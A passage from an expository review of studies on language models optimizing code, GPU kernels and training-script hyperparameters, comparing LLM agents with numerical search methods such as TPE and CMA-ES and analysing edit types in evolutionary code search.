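| Netty | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Presto | 13.42 | 4.99 | 1.48 |
| RoaringBitmap | 1.92 | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The developers did better in every project, but the method favors them. When a task had several benchmarks, Yi and colleagues used the one where the developers' patch gained most, so a model that sped up something else might get no credit.

Some working patches also slowed the code, which the averages don't show. With both kinds of help, 2 of Gemini's 41 working patches and 7 of DeepSeek-R1's 30 made the code more than 5% slower. The worst slowdown came on a Netty task in which the developers had gained 21% by reusing the most recently returned object first, because its data was probably still in the processor's cache. DeepSeek-R1 instead diagnosed a thread synchronization problem and restructured a heavily used method. One of its versions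 ran at 0.34 times the original speed, possibly because the larger method prevented one of Java's usual run-time optimizations.

Descriptions of the problem generally helped. In one Presto task, the developers avoided a slow calculation and made the benchmark about 145,000 times faster. Gemini made it 3% faster when given the description or the benchmark alone, and about 118,000 times faster when given both. But a description can also lead a model to a weak solution. In one Kafka task, the developers had made the code only 5% faster with a complicated, platform-specific change. Without a description, both models processed the data in chunks and made the code between 2.3 and 2.6 times faster. With the description, they made it 5% or 6% faster, about the same as the developers.

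Gemini's best result relative to the developers also came without a description. In another Kafka task, the developers had split a lock so that threads waited for each other less, which gave a speedup of 1.28. Given only the code and the benchmark, Gemini found cases where the program did not need the lock and achieved a speedup of 8.81. With the other three prompts, its speedups were between 1.14 and 1.26.

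### Faster graphics code with different output

A patch can also save time by leaving out work that the program needs. In *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels*, Hu and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini and Claude to speed up a *kernel*, a function that runs in many parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU). This kernel draws three-dimensional scenes from large numbers of soft, colored blobs.

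A single request was often enough to speed up the original kernel. GPT-5 cut the time for one scene from 4.71 to 3.76 milliseconds, DeepSeek and Gemini achieved smaller gains, and only Claude's version failed.

The same models did much worse on Seele, a version that experts had already made faster. All four changed what the kernel computed. GPT-5 introduced a faster way for threads to share information, but it also removed an inner loop as redundant, which made the images visibly worse. After Hu and Zhou restored the loop by hand, the kernel was 6% faster than the experts' version. They also repaired GPT-5's code for TC-GS, another expert-tuned version, but the repaired code was no longer faster than the original, taking 0.44 milliseconds against 0.43.

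Hu and Zhou then tested whether the four models could catch such errors by having each compare the original Seele kernel with all four faulty versions. GPT-5 recognised every faulty version as different, DeepSeek two, and Gemini and Claude one each. GPT-5 could not repair the differences it found. Because all four versions were faulty, the experiment did not measure how often GPT-5 would reject a correct optimization.

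A speedup can also depend on the input used to find it. Hu and Zhou ran an automated search that tried many versions of the original kernel on one image. The best version was 68% faster on that image but 38% faster on average across other scenes, close to the 39% speedup of the version they tuned by hand.

### Small kernels and profiler data

Zaeed, Islam and Inđić (2025) had far fewer failures in *OPAL* with GPT-4o, a 2024 model older than any in SWE-Opt. Their system, Opal, collects measurements of a GPU kernel and puts a summary of them in the prompt. The measurements show which lines make threads wait, whether computation or memory limits the speed, and which hardware events are associated with long running times. GPT-4o must link each change to one of these measurements and separately list any idea it rates as too uncertain to apply.

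Across 1,640 experiments, all but one of the generated versions passed the benchmarks' output checks. Some experiments tested the same edit on different inputs, so there were probably far fewer distinct edits. When GPT-4o had all three kinds of measurement, its edits reduced running time by an average of 31.8% to 44.5%, depending on the kernel.

In one kernel, the measurements showed inefficient memory access. GPT-4o added a keyword declaring that two pointers never refer to the same memory, which lets the compiler reorder memory operations. Running time fell by 43% to 45% on every input tested. When the researchers measured the kernel again, the waiting at the affected lines had roughly halved, so the gain had the predicted cause.

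The one failure came from a vague description of a hardware event. GPT-4o responded with an instruction that reinterprets an integer's bits as a decimal number instead of converting the integer, which gives a different value. Once the researchers clarified the description, it chose the correct conversion.

Opal's results probably reflect easier tasks rather than greater ability, since GPT-4o is an older model. The tasks were much smaller, with kernels of 2 to 195 lines, and GPT-4o could see everything it needed to change. The kernels also seem to have had more obvious inefficiencies left than Seele or TC-GS. Hu and Zhou's results fit this explanation, because the same models that sped up the original kernel broke the expert-tuned ones.

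The profiler data probably also mattered. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the code, it made no optimizations. In Hu and Zhou's automated search, adding profiler data to a list of suggested optimizations raised the average speedup from 16% to 38%. The data helped GPT-5 discard suggestions that addressed memory traffic, which was not the kernel's bottleneck.

Opal's checks may also have accepted changes that stricter ones would reject. One of GPT-4o's edits to XSBench, a program based on nuclear reactor simulations, counted as correct even though it replaced double-precision numbers with single-precision ones, which are faster but less exact. Some timings are also surprising. On AMD hardware, an edit to how a program launched its kernels cut the running time of a simple array calculation by 99.5%. Zaeed and colleagues attribute this to the removal of unnecessary waiting, but if the edit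 also made the timer stop before the GPU finished, much of the gain would not be real.

### Passing tests with the wrong output

*SysLLMatic* combines profiler data with a catalog of 43 optimization techniques. In its evaluation, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, optimized five Java applications of 8,000 to 400,000 lines. All five passed their tests afterwards, but a separate check of program output found that one, the code-analysis tool PMD, gave wrong results for 2 of the 601 files it analyzed. The tests ran about 74% of the instructions in the parts of PMD that had changed. Among 145 small C++ programs that passed their tests after GPT-4o optimized them, the researchers found one with its main function removed.

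These errors were rare, but large speedups were also rare in the Java applications. The average speedup across the five applications was 1.54, mostly because of BioJava, a biology program that ran 3.62 times as fast after GPT-4.1 spread its work over several processor cores. The other four averaged about 1.02. The edited BioJava used more than twice as many processor cycles but less than half the energy. Ordinary compiler settings beat GPT-4.1's edits on three of the five applications but slowed the other two by 20% to 40%.

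The amount of surrounding code that the model could see and change also affected correctness. In a test on five small scientific programs in Java, GPT-4o edited either the single function that took the most time or the whole class (a group of related functions and data) that contained it. All five programs remained correct after whole-class edits, but only three did after single-function edits, although some of the single-function speedups were larger. The researchers found that the single-function edits often broke assumptions that other parts of the class relied on.

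The result suggests that modular editing depends on each unit being self-contained, though five programs are a small sample. A function can depend on data and conventions that its inputs and outputs do not show. A model restricted to editing that function then lacks information it needs, and its mistakes can still break other parts of the program. The researchers therefore had the model edit whole classes in the larger applications.

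## Hyperparameter edits to a model's training script

Scripts that train neural networks depend on many settings, called *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Theory gives only rough guidance on good values, so researchers mostly try some values, train the network and look at the score.

In *Autoresearch*, the program behind Karpathy's two-day run of 700 experiments, a coding agent edits one file, `train.py`, which contains the network, the training loop and their settings. The script then trains a small language model for exactly five minutes. Separate code, which the agent may not change, scores the result, and the agent keeps an edit only if it improves the score. A faster GPU completes more training in five minutes and may do best with different settings, so results do not carry over between machines, as the blogger adlrocha notes in *Auto-research*.

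Ferreira and colleagues used autoresearch to test whether language models are well suited to tuning hyperparameters. They compared nine methods: four numerical ones, four that rely on a language model, and a hybrid called Centaur. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for nearly 300 full trials, and they repeated every run with three random seeds. The time language models spent writing proposals did not count toward the 24 hours.

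### The score and the 14 constants

Autoresearch scores a model by its *validation bits per byte*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, or *token*. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, it costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. The score adds up these costs over a text that the model did not train on, and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

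bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *B* is the number of bytes and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair between models that split text differently.

The original script scored about 0.991 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so the model could compress the text to about an eighth of its size. The best methods lowered the score by less than 2%, but an expert had written and tuned the script.

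Eight of the nine methods could change only the 14 constants that Ferreira and colleagues had extracted from the script. Thirteen are numbers, and the last is a choice among six patterns that set how much of the preceding text each layer of the network uses. The researchers set the allowed ranges by hand. The number of layers, for example, could vary from 4 to 24, with a default of 8, and one of the learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, with a default of 0.04. These ranges excluded absurd values, so even the numerical methods relied on a little human knowledge.

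The ninth method was an agent modeled on Karpathy's. It received the best script so far and the results of earlier trials, could change anything in the script, and returned a complete new version.

### How TPE and CMA-ES use earlier trials

*TPE*, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts the finished trials into a small group with good scores and a larger group with bad ones. It then estimates how common each value of a hyperparameter is in the two groups. If *l*(*x*) is the estimate for the good group and *g*(*x*) the estimate for the bad group, TPE looks for values with a high ratio

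*l*(*x*) / *g*(*x*).

If learning rates near 0.02 are common among the good trials and rare among the bad ones, the next trial will probably use a learning rate near 0.02.

*CMA-ES*, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws its candidates from a cloud of possible settings. The cloud is a normal distribution in as many dimensions as there are hyperparameters:

*x* ~ *N*(*μ*, *σ*²*C*).

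The mean *μ* is the center of the cloud, the step size *σ* sets its width, and the covariance matrix *C* sets its shape. After a batch of trials, CMA-ES moves the mean towards the settings that scored best, stretches the cloud in directions that led to improvements, and adjusts its overall width. If deeper networks work well only with smaller batches of training data, *C* comes to reflect that link, and later candidates tend to change the two values together.

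Neither method uses information about what the constants do, so both would work the same way if the names were scrambled. Engineers use similar methods to tune constants in evolved programs and gains in robot controllers. A third numerical method, *SMAC*, uses a large set of decision trees to predict the scores of untried settings, and the fourth is random search.

### Numerical search against the language models

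The table shows each method's best score, averaged over three seeds, with the standard deviation. The two versions of LLAMBO use a language model to predict how well candidate settings will score. Bayesian optimization normally uses a statistical model for this.

| Method | May change | Best bits per byte | Out-of-memory crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | – | about 0.991 | – |
| TPE | 14 constants | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
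| SMAC | 14 constants | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 constants | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Random search | 14 constants | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, as first published, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 constants | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 constants | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 constants | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
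| Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | any code | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |

Every method found some improvement, as expected when the loop keeps only better scores. The code-editing agent with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, lowered the score by about 0.0096, about two-thirds of TPE's 0.0142 reduction. The numerical methods also found equally good settings about four times faster.

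With Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent nearly matched TPE, finishing 0.0002 behind. That gap is about a tenth of the spread between TPE's own runs, so three seeds are too few to separate the two. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing still falls short of the best numerical method, but a tie is an equally good interpretation of these results. However, the agent needed a frontier model and freedom to change the whole script to come this close.

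The evidence is much clearer for the language-model agent that could change only the constants. Its edits were safe, but they improved the score by just 0.0006, and it did worse than random search. It hardly moved from its starting values. Ferreira and colleagues scaled each numerical constant's allowed range to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between consecutive trials. The agent's average step was 0.057, compared with 0.413 for TPE and 1.382 for random search.

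The same Qwen model did far better when it could edit the code. Changes to the script's logic may explain that, or the model may have made bolder changes when it wrote a full script than when it filled in a list of values. The study did not measure the gains from new constants and new logic separately. Model size also mattered more for code editing. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, the code-editing agent reached only 0.9910, essentially the original score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced scripts that failed in 87% to 94% of trials.

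These scores do not come from a held-out test, so the best of several hundred trials will look a little better than it is. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, guard against this by accepting a change only if it also improves a held-out score. The bias in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison probably affects the methods about equally, since all completed a similar number of trials.

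### Out-of-memory crashes

In this experiment, edits most often did damage by making the script run out of GPU memory and crash. The script being edited always runs, so the crash rate measures how often a single proposed edit breaks working code. The evaluator caught every crash and recorded a score of 100, far worse than any valid result, to steer the search away from such settings.

TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid out-of-memory crashes. Random search crashed in 56% of trials, and the two versions of LLAMBO crashed in 48% and 61%, even though Ferreira and colleagues describe both as having the full history of trials. They attribute this to the trouble small and mid-sized models have keeping track of a search. TPE and CMA-ES update a numerical summary after every trial, whereas a language model gets a long list of settings and scores and has to work out again each time which regions are likely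 to crash. This is hard to do by reading the list, because memory use depends on several constants at once. For example, a deep network may fit in memory with a small batch but crash with a large one.

The 61% has a simpler explanation. The Optuna version of LLAMBO hid failed trials from the part of the method that predicts scores, so the model could not have learned from them there. It also chose the attention pattern at random. The 48% is better evidence of a tracking problem, because the version that produced it showed the model the failures. But the researchers turned off Qwen's extended reasoning and limited its answers to 2,048 tokens, and a model with more room to reason might have noticed the pattern in the failures.

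Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of settings. The results support this only in part. SMAC crashed in 36% of trials and still came second among the numerical methods, while the restricted agent almost never crashed and came last. A crashed trial also wasted little time, ending in less than 30 seconds instead of five minutes. By the published averages, the Optuna version of LLAMBO still completed about 245 valid trials per run, compared with about 282 for TPE. Losing 37 trials can hardly explain the difference in their scores. The high crash rate looks more like a sign that the search was not learning from its results.

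The code-editing agent's crash rate fell from 19% with the smallest Qwen model to 5% with Opus and 3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models therefore seem to be better at judging how much memory an edit will use.

### Centaur: CMA-ES with occasional overrides

Language models have some knowledge that numerical methods lack, such as which batch sizes suit a GPU. Ferreira and colleagues designed *Centaur* to add this knowledge to CMA-ES while leaving CMA-ES in charge of most of the search. Each trial has four steps:

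1. CMA-ES draws a candidate from its current cloud of settings.
2. On a random 30% of trials, the language model receives that candidate, the mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. It can keep the candidate or override it.
3. The script trains for five minutes with the chosen settings.
4. CMA-ES updates its cloud with the result, even if the settings came from the language model.

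The researchers picked CMA-ES because its internal state is easy to put into a prompt. The mean is an ordinary list of settings, and the step size is a single number.

When allowed to override CMA-ES's proposals, the 0.8B Qwen model did so 95% of the time and the 27B model did so 100% of the time. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, a learning rate of 0.208, and long-range attention in every layer. The language model rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the hardware. It also raised the learning rate to 0.3 and switched every layer to short-range attention, which uses less memory. The trial scored 0.9837, a new best for that run. Since several values changed at once, the trial does not show which changes helped.

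Centaur averaged 0.9763 ± 0.0005 with the 27B model and 0.9766 ± 0.0008 with the 0.8B model. Both averages are better than TPE's, but by 0.0005 or less, while TPE's own runs varied by 0.0019. They are also about 0.002 better than the average for CMA-ES alone, but CMA-ES runs ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. The three Centaur runs varied much less, so the overrides may have prevented bad runs, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread.

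With Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739 ± 0.0012, the best average in the study. This is 0.0029 better than TPE, or a little over twice the standard error of the difference. It is the experiment's strongest evidence that a language model can improve numerical search, but more seeds are needed to be confident. CMA-ES on its own came within 0.0002 of Centaur's average in its best run.

Ferreira and colleagues also counted where the improvements came from in one run. The language model chose the settings in 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 new best scores, a success rate of 7%, compared with about 10% for the trials that CMA-ES chose. They take this as evidence that the model adds something CMA-ES would not find alone. The count doesn't establish that, because CMA-ES might have found as many improvements in the same 88 trials.

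The results depend heavily on how often the language model intervenes. Each average below is over two seeds, except in the 30% row, which has three.

| Share of trials given to the language model | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

The differences between 10% and 50% are too small and irregular to identify a best share. At 80%, both versions did worse than CMA-ES alone, and the 27B version did about as well as the restricted agent. CMA-ES still updated after every trial, but it proposed too few trials to benefit from those updates.

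### Newer models and other tuning tasks

In an outside test, Centaur finished behind Ax, a standard package for Bayesian optimization, on all 11 problems. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) ran Centaur with Claude Opus 4.8, using ten seeds per problem, in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. Three of the problems involved tuning a neural network's hyperparameters. The table gives the median distance between each method's best result and the best possible one, so lower is better.

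| Data set | Evenly spread samples | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 |
| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 |

On two of the three, Centaur did worse than spreading the trials evenly over the range. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that it adapts too late because it starts with several CMA-ES trials and then uses the language model only at a fixed rate.

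Sara, the paper's own system, reverses the roles by putting the language model in charge. The model can ask a Bayesian optimizer for predictions and candidates, narrow the search range, and accept or change the optimizer's suggestions. On artificial test functions with no description, Sara roughly matched Ax. On simulated chemical reactions, where the prompt named the reaction and its settings, it did better than Ax. LLAMBO also started well on the reactions but then stalled far from the optimum. For the Suzuki reaction, its final gap was 38.6, compared with 1.3 for Ax and 0.5 for Sara. In these tests the language model was good at finding the right region but struggled to find the best values within it.

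Language models may compare best with other search methods when there are only a few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on 30 machine-learning projects, with five trials after the original settings. It scored the last trial on a scale where 0 matches the original settings and 1 matches a published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, while random search scored −0.03 and TPE −0.11. TPE had very few results to learn from, and it chose settings at random until it had at least two.

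Scoring the last trial also leaves out the usual acceptance rule. When Huai and colleagues scored the best of the five trials instead, random search rose to 0.33 and TPE to 0.30. Both then beat all six open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, the best of which scored 0.20. Claude still led with 0.47, but GPT-5.5's 0.35 was too close to random search's score to tell which was better.

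One of those open models, Llama-3.1-8B, raised accuracy on one task from 83.5% with the original settings to 85.0% at its first attempt, but it kept changing the settings and finished at 81.0%. Models do make some use of earlier results, though. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of the intermediate trials from Qwen3-32B, its average score on the last trial fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) reports results for newer models on autoresearch itself. The company gave Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 123 experiments each, with three seeds, and published the scores without saying which model was which. The averages were 0.9781, 0.9793 and 0.9822. These are close to the code-editing results of Ferreira and colleagues and took fewer than half as many experiments, but Sakana AI used a different GPU, so the scores are not directly comparable. Sakana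 AI did not run a numerical optimizer for comparison, so it is still unknown whether the newest models beat TPE on this script.

Code-editing agents can also make changes that no search over existing constants would find. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes an agent that worked on a related training script with a fixed time limit. The agent traced a slowdown to the software that computed the network's attention step and fixed it. Later edits used the time saved to train on more text, and the model's score improved.

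Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, measured how often agents make this kind of deeper change. They gave agents four hours to improve the training method in each of ten research projects, then ran the edited code from scratch and scored it with an evaluator that the agents could not use. On their scale, the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The agents, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, averaged 0.166 over 290 attempts. Of those attempts, 124 (43%) scored below the original code, including 19 that produced no usable model. Many of the other losses were small enough to be noise. On one task, for example, the original code's raw score was 0.436, and most attempts scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

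A separate language model sorted the 263 edits by what they changed. Of these, 141 altered only how the training run was carried out, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved version of the model to keep, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 also changed how the model learns, such as the quantity that training minimizes, and averaged 0.226. Part of that gap came from one task on which several agents achieved a perfect score by replacing trial-and-error learning with imitation of correct solutions. Without that task, the averages were 0.128 and 0.182. Stronger agents also attempted deeper changes more often, so the remaining gap may partly reflect the agents' ability.

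## Constants and structure in evolutionary code search

The autoresearch agent edits a single script and keeps an edit only if it improves the score. An evolutionary coding agent stores many programs, so it can return to an older version or follow several ideas in parallel. In each iteration, the framework (the software that runs the loop) picks one stored program, the *parent*, for the language model to edit. The parent usually has a high score, and the prompt often includes other good programs. The framework then stores the edited program with its score.

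A program's *lineage* is the chain of parents back to the starting program. Frameworks sometimes pick weaker parents for variety, so a lineage can include edits that lowered the score.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this method to find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Its successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

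### Nine types of edit

Results like these are the best of thousands of proposals, and the typical edit may look quite different. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore recorded entire runs in a data set, *EvoTrace*, which covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each and contains 10,479 edits. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical constructions in Python, such as packing circles into a square. The other ten were C++ problems from the contest site AtCoder, where programs earn points for the quality of their solutions. An accompanying tool, *EvoReplay*, can rerun a recorded program with changes or send a recorded prompt to a model again.

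A language model labeled each edit with one or more of nine types.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | numerical values or settings | a new cooling rate for a search |
| Local refinement | a detail of an existing routine | a bonus for boundary positions in a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | the approach in a core part of the algorithm | a formula in place of a trial of many graph sizes |
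| Composition | a new component beside the old ones | an extra kind of move in a search |
| Efficiency | the cost of getting the same result | a partial sort in place of a full one |
| Bug fix | a defect | a check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | a step or feature, which disappears | removal of a final search phase |
| Refactor | the organization of the code, but not its behavior | a type definition moved further up |
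| External dependency | the libraries that the program imports | a rewrite that uses JAX, a numerical library |

To check the labels, one researcher labeled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the edits. Agreement was good for every type except external dependency.

The labels describe what an edit did to the code, which may not be why the score changed. In the refactoring example, moving a type definition raised the score by 9,248 points. A pure refactor cannot raise a working program's score that much, so the old version probably did not compile. In the efficiency example, the score rose by about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, which is close to the largest number a 64-bit integer can hold. The parent's score was probably a placeholder for failure. Some of the recorded gains therefore probably came from repairing broken programs.

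The nine types also include no category for edits that do nothing. In *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement*, Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort 3,232 patches that three models had written for Java projects, and it labeled 2,711 of them "No change". In a hand-labeled sample, the classifier was right about only two-thirds of the patches overall, but it did better on this category, at 85%.

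### Common edits and useful edits

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit in EvoTrace, but the types most likely to raise the score were rarer. Pelleriti and colleagues compared types by *odds ratio*, which is the odds of a higher score for edits of one type divided by the odds for all other edits. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies (104 edits), 1.61 for efficiency (464) and 1.55 for architectural changes (1,075).

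Suppose, for example, that 20% of other edits raise the score, which is odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.58 would increase the odds to about 0.9, so 47% of edits with a new dependency would raise the score. For the other two types of edit, 28% or 29% would.

The 3.58 is the least reliable of the three ratios because it is based on the fewest edits and on the only label about which the model and the human checker disagreed. Edits that add a new library also tend to introduce a new algorithm. For example, the edit that introduced JAX replaced nearly the whole program, and the model also labeled it an architectural change. About two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, so none of the ratios isolates the effect of one kind of change.

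Tuning edits look better by another measure. They were 1.32 times as common among edits that produced a new best score as among all edits, and 1.27 times as common in the lineages of the final programs. Only efficiency edits were clearly more over-represented in both groups, at 1.49 and 1.42 times.

Both findings can be true, because beating the parent is easier than beating every program so far. A new algorithm may score much higher than a weak parent but still lower than the best program, while a slightly better constant in the best program sets a new record. Tuning also often accompanied other changes, so some of its apparent success may be due to them. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most score gains come from a few rare types of edit, but their odds ratios cannot establish this because they measure how often a type of edit helps, not how much it raises the score.

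Most edits of every type were not part of the sequence that led to the final program. Out of about 100 programs, the final one was six steps from the starting program in the median mathematical run and four in the median contest run.

### The tuning gap

If so many edits change constants, a numerical optimizer might do part of the work more cheaply. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on programs from the middle of their runs. Let *f* be the evaluator's score. For a program with structure *s*₀, the best score that tuning alone can reach is

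*T*(*s*₀) = max over *θ* of *f*(*s*₀(*θ*)).

If *E* is the best score that the whole evolutionary run reached, the *tuning gap* is

Δ(*s*₀) = *E* − *T*(*s*₀).

If the gap is positive, the run found a program that beats the intermediate program *s*₀ with any choice of constants. Otherwise, tuning the constants in *s*₀ would have done at least as well as the rest of the run.

To estimate *T*, a DeepSeek model read each program once and listed up to eight constants to tune, with a range for each. A script then moved these constants into a block at the top of the file. A Bayesian optimizer tried 24 settings. It chose the first eight at random and the other 16 using a statistical model of the results so far.

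Tuning the constants improved 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. In practice, an acceptance rule would keep the original constants in those six cases. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the entire run. The tuned version matched or beat it in 13 cases, and the median difference was 0.025 in favor of tuning.

The largest gain from tuning was on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evolutionary run ended at 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run gave 0.886, which is 0.365 higher.

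The optimizer ran only 24 trials and may have missed the best constants, so the estimate of *T* may understate what tuning can do but cannot overstate it. The test is good evidence that the later edits in these mathematical runs added little beyond what a short numerical search could have supplied.

The intermediate programs came from the model's earlier edits, and the optimizer could only tune structures that the model had already built, so this result is not evidence that the model's edits were useless or harmful. The optimizer also relied on a language model's knowledge, because a model chose the constants and their ranges.

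Some of the improvement may also have come from extra computation. The constants that the model could select included the number of iterations and restarts, with ranges that let the optimizer increase them fivefold or tenfold. A program with these increases may score higher just because it searches for longer, within the evaluator's time limit. Where a program's result depends on chance, the best of 24 runs will also overstate its typical performance.

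### Good structures with badly chosen constants

Constants can also affect which structures survive. A model that proposes a new algorithm must also choose its constants, and the evaluator scores the two together. The loop may therefore discard a good algorithm because its constants were poorly chosen. Gallego (2026) calls this *parametric aliasing* in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*.

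With *T*(*s*) again standing for the best score that tuning can reach, and *θ̂* for the model's guesses, the score lost to bad constants is

*L*(*s*) = *T*(*s*) − *f*(*s*(*θ̂*)).

A loop that compares untuned scores will prefer a worse structure *s*′ to a better one *s* whenever

*L*(*s*) − *L*(*s*′) > *T*(*s*) − *T*(*s*′).

Suppose structure A could score 10 but scores 4 with its guessed constants, while structure B could score 8 and scores 7 with its own. The guessed constants lower A's score by 6 points and B's by 1. That 5-point difference exceeds A's 2-point advantage in potential score, so the loop keeps B.

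Gallego's remedy is to have the model write a program with gaps where the constants belong, along with a range and a first guess for each. CMA-ES then tunes the constants, and the loop compares programs by their scores after tuning. The table shows results with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the hardest version of each of three tasks: scheduling work to meet a deadline on cheap cloud machines that may disappear, routing data between cloud providers, and dividing a team of simulated agents' time between picking apples and cleaning a river.

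| Task | Model alone | CMA-ES on a fixed program | Model and CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling (cost, lower is better) | $126.9 | $124.4 | $120.5 |
| Routing (cost, lower is better) | $213.3 | $317.4 | $168.7 |
| River cleaning (welfare, higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

In the river task, one of Gemini's proposals had the worst score before tuning (−0.10) and the best score after it (0.582). A loop without tuning would have discarded it.

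The comparison favors the combined method, because CMA-ES could evaluate each structure 100 times while the model alone made three proposals. Gallego argues that this is fair when an evaluation takes seconds and a model call takes minutes. It would not be fair for a training script that needs five minutes per trial. The combined method's advantage shrank from roughly 10–20% to 5–10% when the stronger GEPA framework proposed the structures. GEPA without tuning did as well as the combined method in two of eight settings.

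A statistical task gives cleaner evidence because the model wrote the same transformation with and without the tuner, and the two versions differed only in one constant. Tuning that constant, instead of having the model guess it, raised the score from about −74 to −13.

AlphaEvolve's matrix program similarly contained a list of ranges from which the evaluation drew the program's hyperparameters. As AlphaEvolve added components, it extended the list from 2 hyperparameters to 13, so a new component did not depend on one guessed value.

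### Deleted lines that come back

Tuning by hand can also keep undoing earlier changes. In one Heilbronn run, the program used *simulated annealing*, a search that accepts some bad moves at first and becomes stricter at a set cooling rate. An edit changed this rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and another restored the old line four iterations later. The line was removed again four iterations after that, then restored after another five.

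Pelleriti and colleagues compared every added line with the lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had been in the program before. These lines typically returned after five iterations, and the share of returning lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. The pattern held for all four frameworks and all five models.

The paper's main text describes these lines as character-for-character identical to the deleted ones. But according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that match except for their numbers, and changes to comments and spacing, so exact returns must make up less than 30%. Part of the rise over time may also be automatic, because the list of deleted lines grows with every edit, giving each new line more chances to match.

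An edit that restores an earlier line may be useful, either because it undoes a mistake or because the rest of the program has changed and an old constant now suits it. In blind bug fixing, by contrast, the whole program repeats and the loop can never leave the cycle. Still, a model that could see which values had already been tried in a program's lineage would probably repeat fewer of them.

The edit format also seems to affect how often a model changes only the numbers in a line. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model returned partial edits, 20% of the changed lines differed from the old lines only in their numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

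Pelleriti and colleagues also used EvoReplay to test whether successful edits were due to luck. They took 36 prompts, most of which had led to a new best score, and sent each one to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, almost never matched the original, and reached a median of 76% of its score. The researchers infer that the gains are broadly reproducible, but 76% of the new score could be well below the parent program's score. In one of their examples, the repeated attempts reached 96% of the original score, which the researchers describe as a return to the parent. These results therefore show that the model can write another working program from the same prompt, but not that it can repeat the improvement.

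### Edits with no selection

Repetition in EvoTrace could come from the frameworks, which keep choosing similar parents. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) eliminated this possible cause in *Mutation Without Variation* by running their experiment without selection. They asked a model to change a small program, accepted any valid program it returned, and repeated this 300 times.

The programs controlled an agent on a grid, in a small language with instructions like "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". The researchers also recorded each program's *skeleton*, which keeps the arrangement of loops and conditionals but replaces every action, direction and test with a general label. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

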